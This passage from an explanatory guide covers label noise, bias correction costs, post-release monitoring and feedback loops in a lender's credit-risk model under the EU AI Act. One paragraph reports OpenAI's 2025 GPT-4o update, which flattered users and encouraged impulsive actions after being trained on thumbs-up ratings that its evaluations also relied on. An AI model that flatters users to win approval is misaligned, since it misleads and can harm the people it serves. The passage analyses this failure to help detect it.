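The last step is to compare costs. Suppose a new labelled record costs €2 and a careful review of an existing one costs €3. The usual factor for symmetric noise, 1/(1 − 2ρ)², determines how many extra records are needed to make up for scattered errors.

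| Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 records | €30,000 | Corrects nearly all the errors |
| Add 5,625 records from the same source | €11,250 | Would offset 10% symmetric noise, but leaves the district's threshold at 71% |
| Review the district's 950 "bad risk" records | €2,850 | Corrects the 450 biased errors |
| Do that review and add 2,750 records from elsewhere | €8,350 | Also offsets the scattered errors |

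The cheapest way to correct the bias is to review the district's 950 "bad risk" records, which contain all of its label errors. Software that flags labels a model finds unlikely might miss these errors, because a model trained on the same records has learned to predict them. The estimates for adding data are less certain because noisy rows helped less in Khan and Misri's experiments than the factor implies, so the lender should check them by training on different amounts of its own data.

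### What a sweep before release cannot reveal

A sweep tests a model only on the data available before release. After release, the pattern of errors can change, as can the link between features and repayment, because staff may start using a new form or a different kind of borrower may apply. The Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release, and the lender could periodically relabel a fresh sample. A sample of 400 would reveal a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% but would usually miss a rise to 12%.

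A sweep also misses errors shared by the training and test labels. Reviewers who share the staff's prejudice will confirm the wrong labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar weakness in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials with small groups of users rely partly on the same ratings. The trial looked favourable, so OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem, but calls this an early assessment.

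A system's decisions can also shape its future training data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but one has 60% of the patrols and therefore 60% of the arrests. If police assign patrols in proportion to predicted arrests, patrols stay split 60 to 40 every year, and each new dataset appears to confirm that split. Article 10 calls for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

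The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so its next training set contains no evidence that the rejections were wrong. It could collect such evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and recording who repays, though it would lose money on some of these loans.
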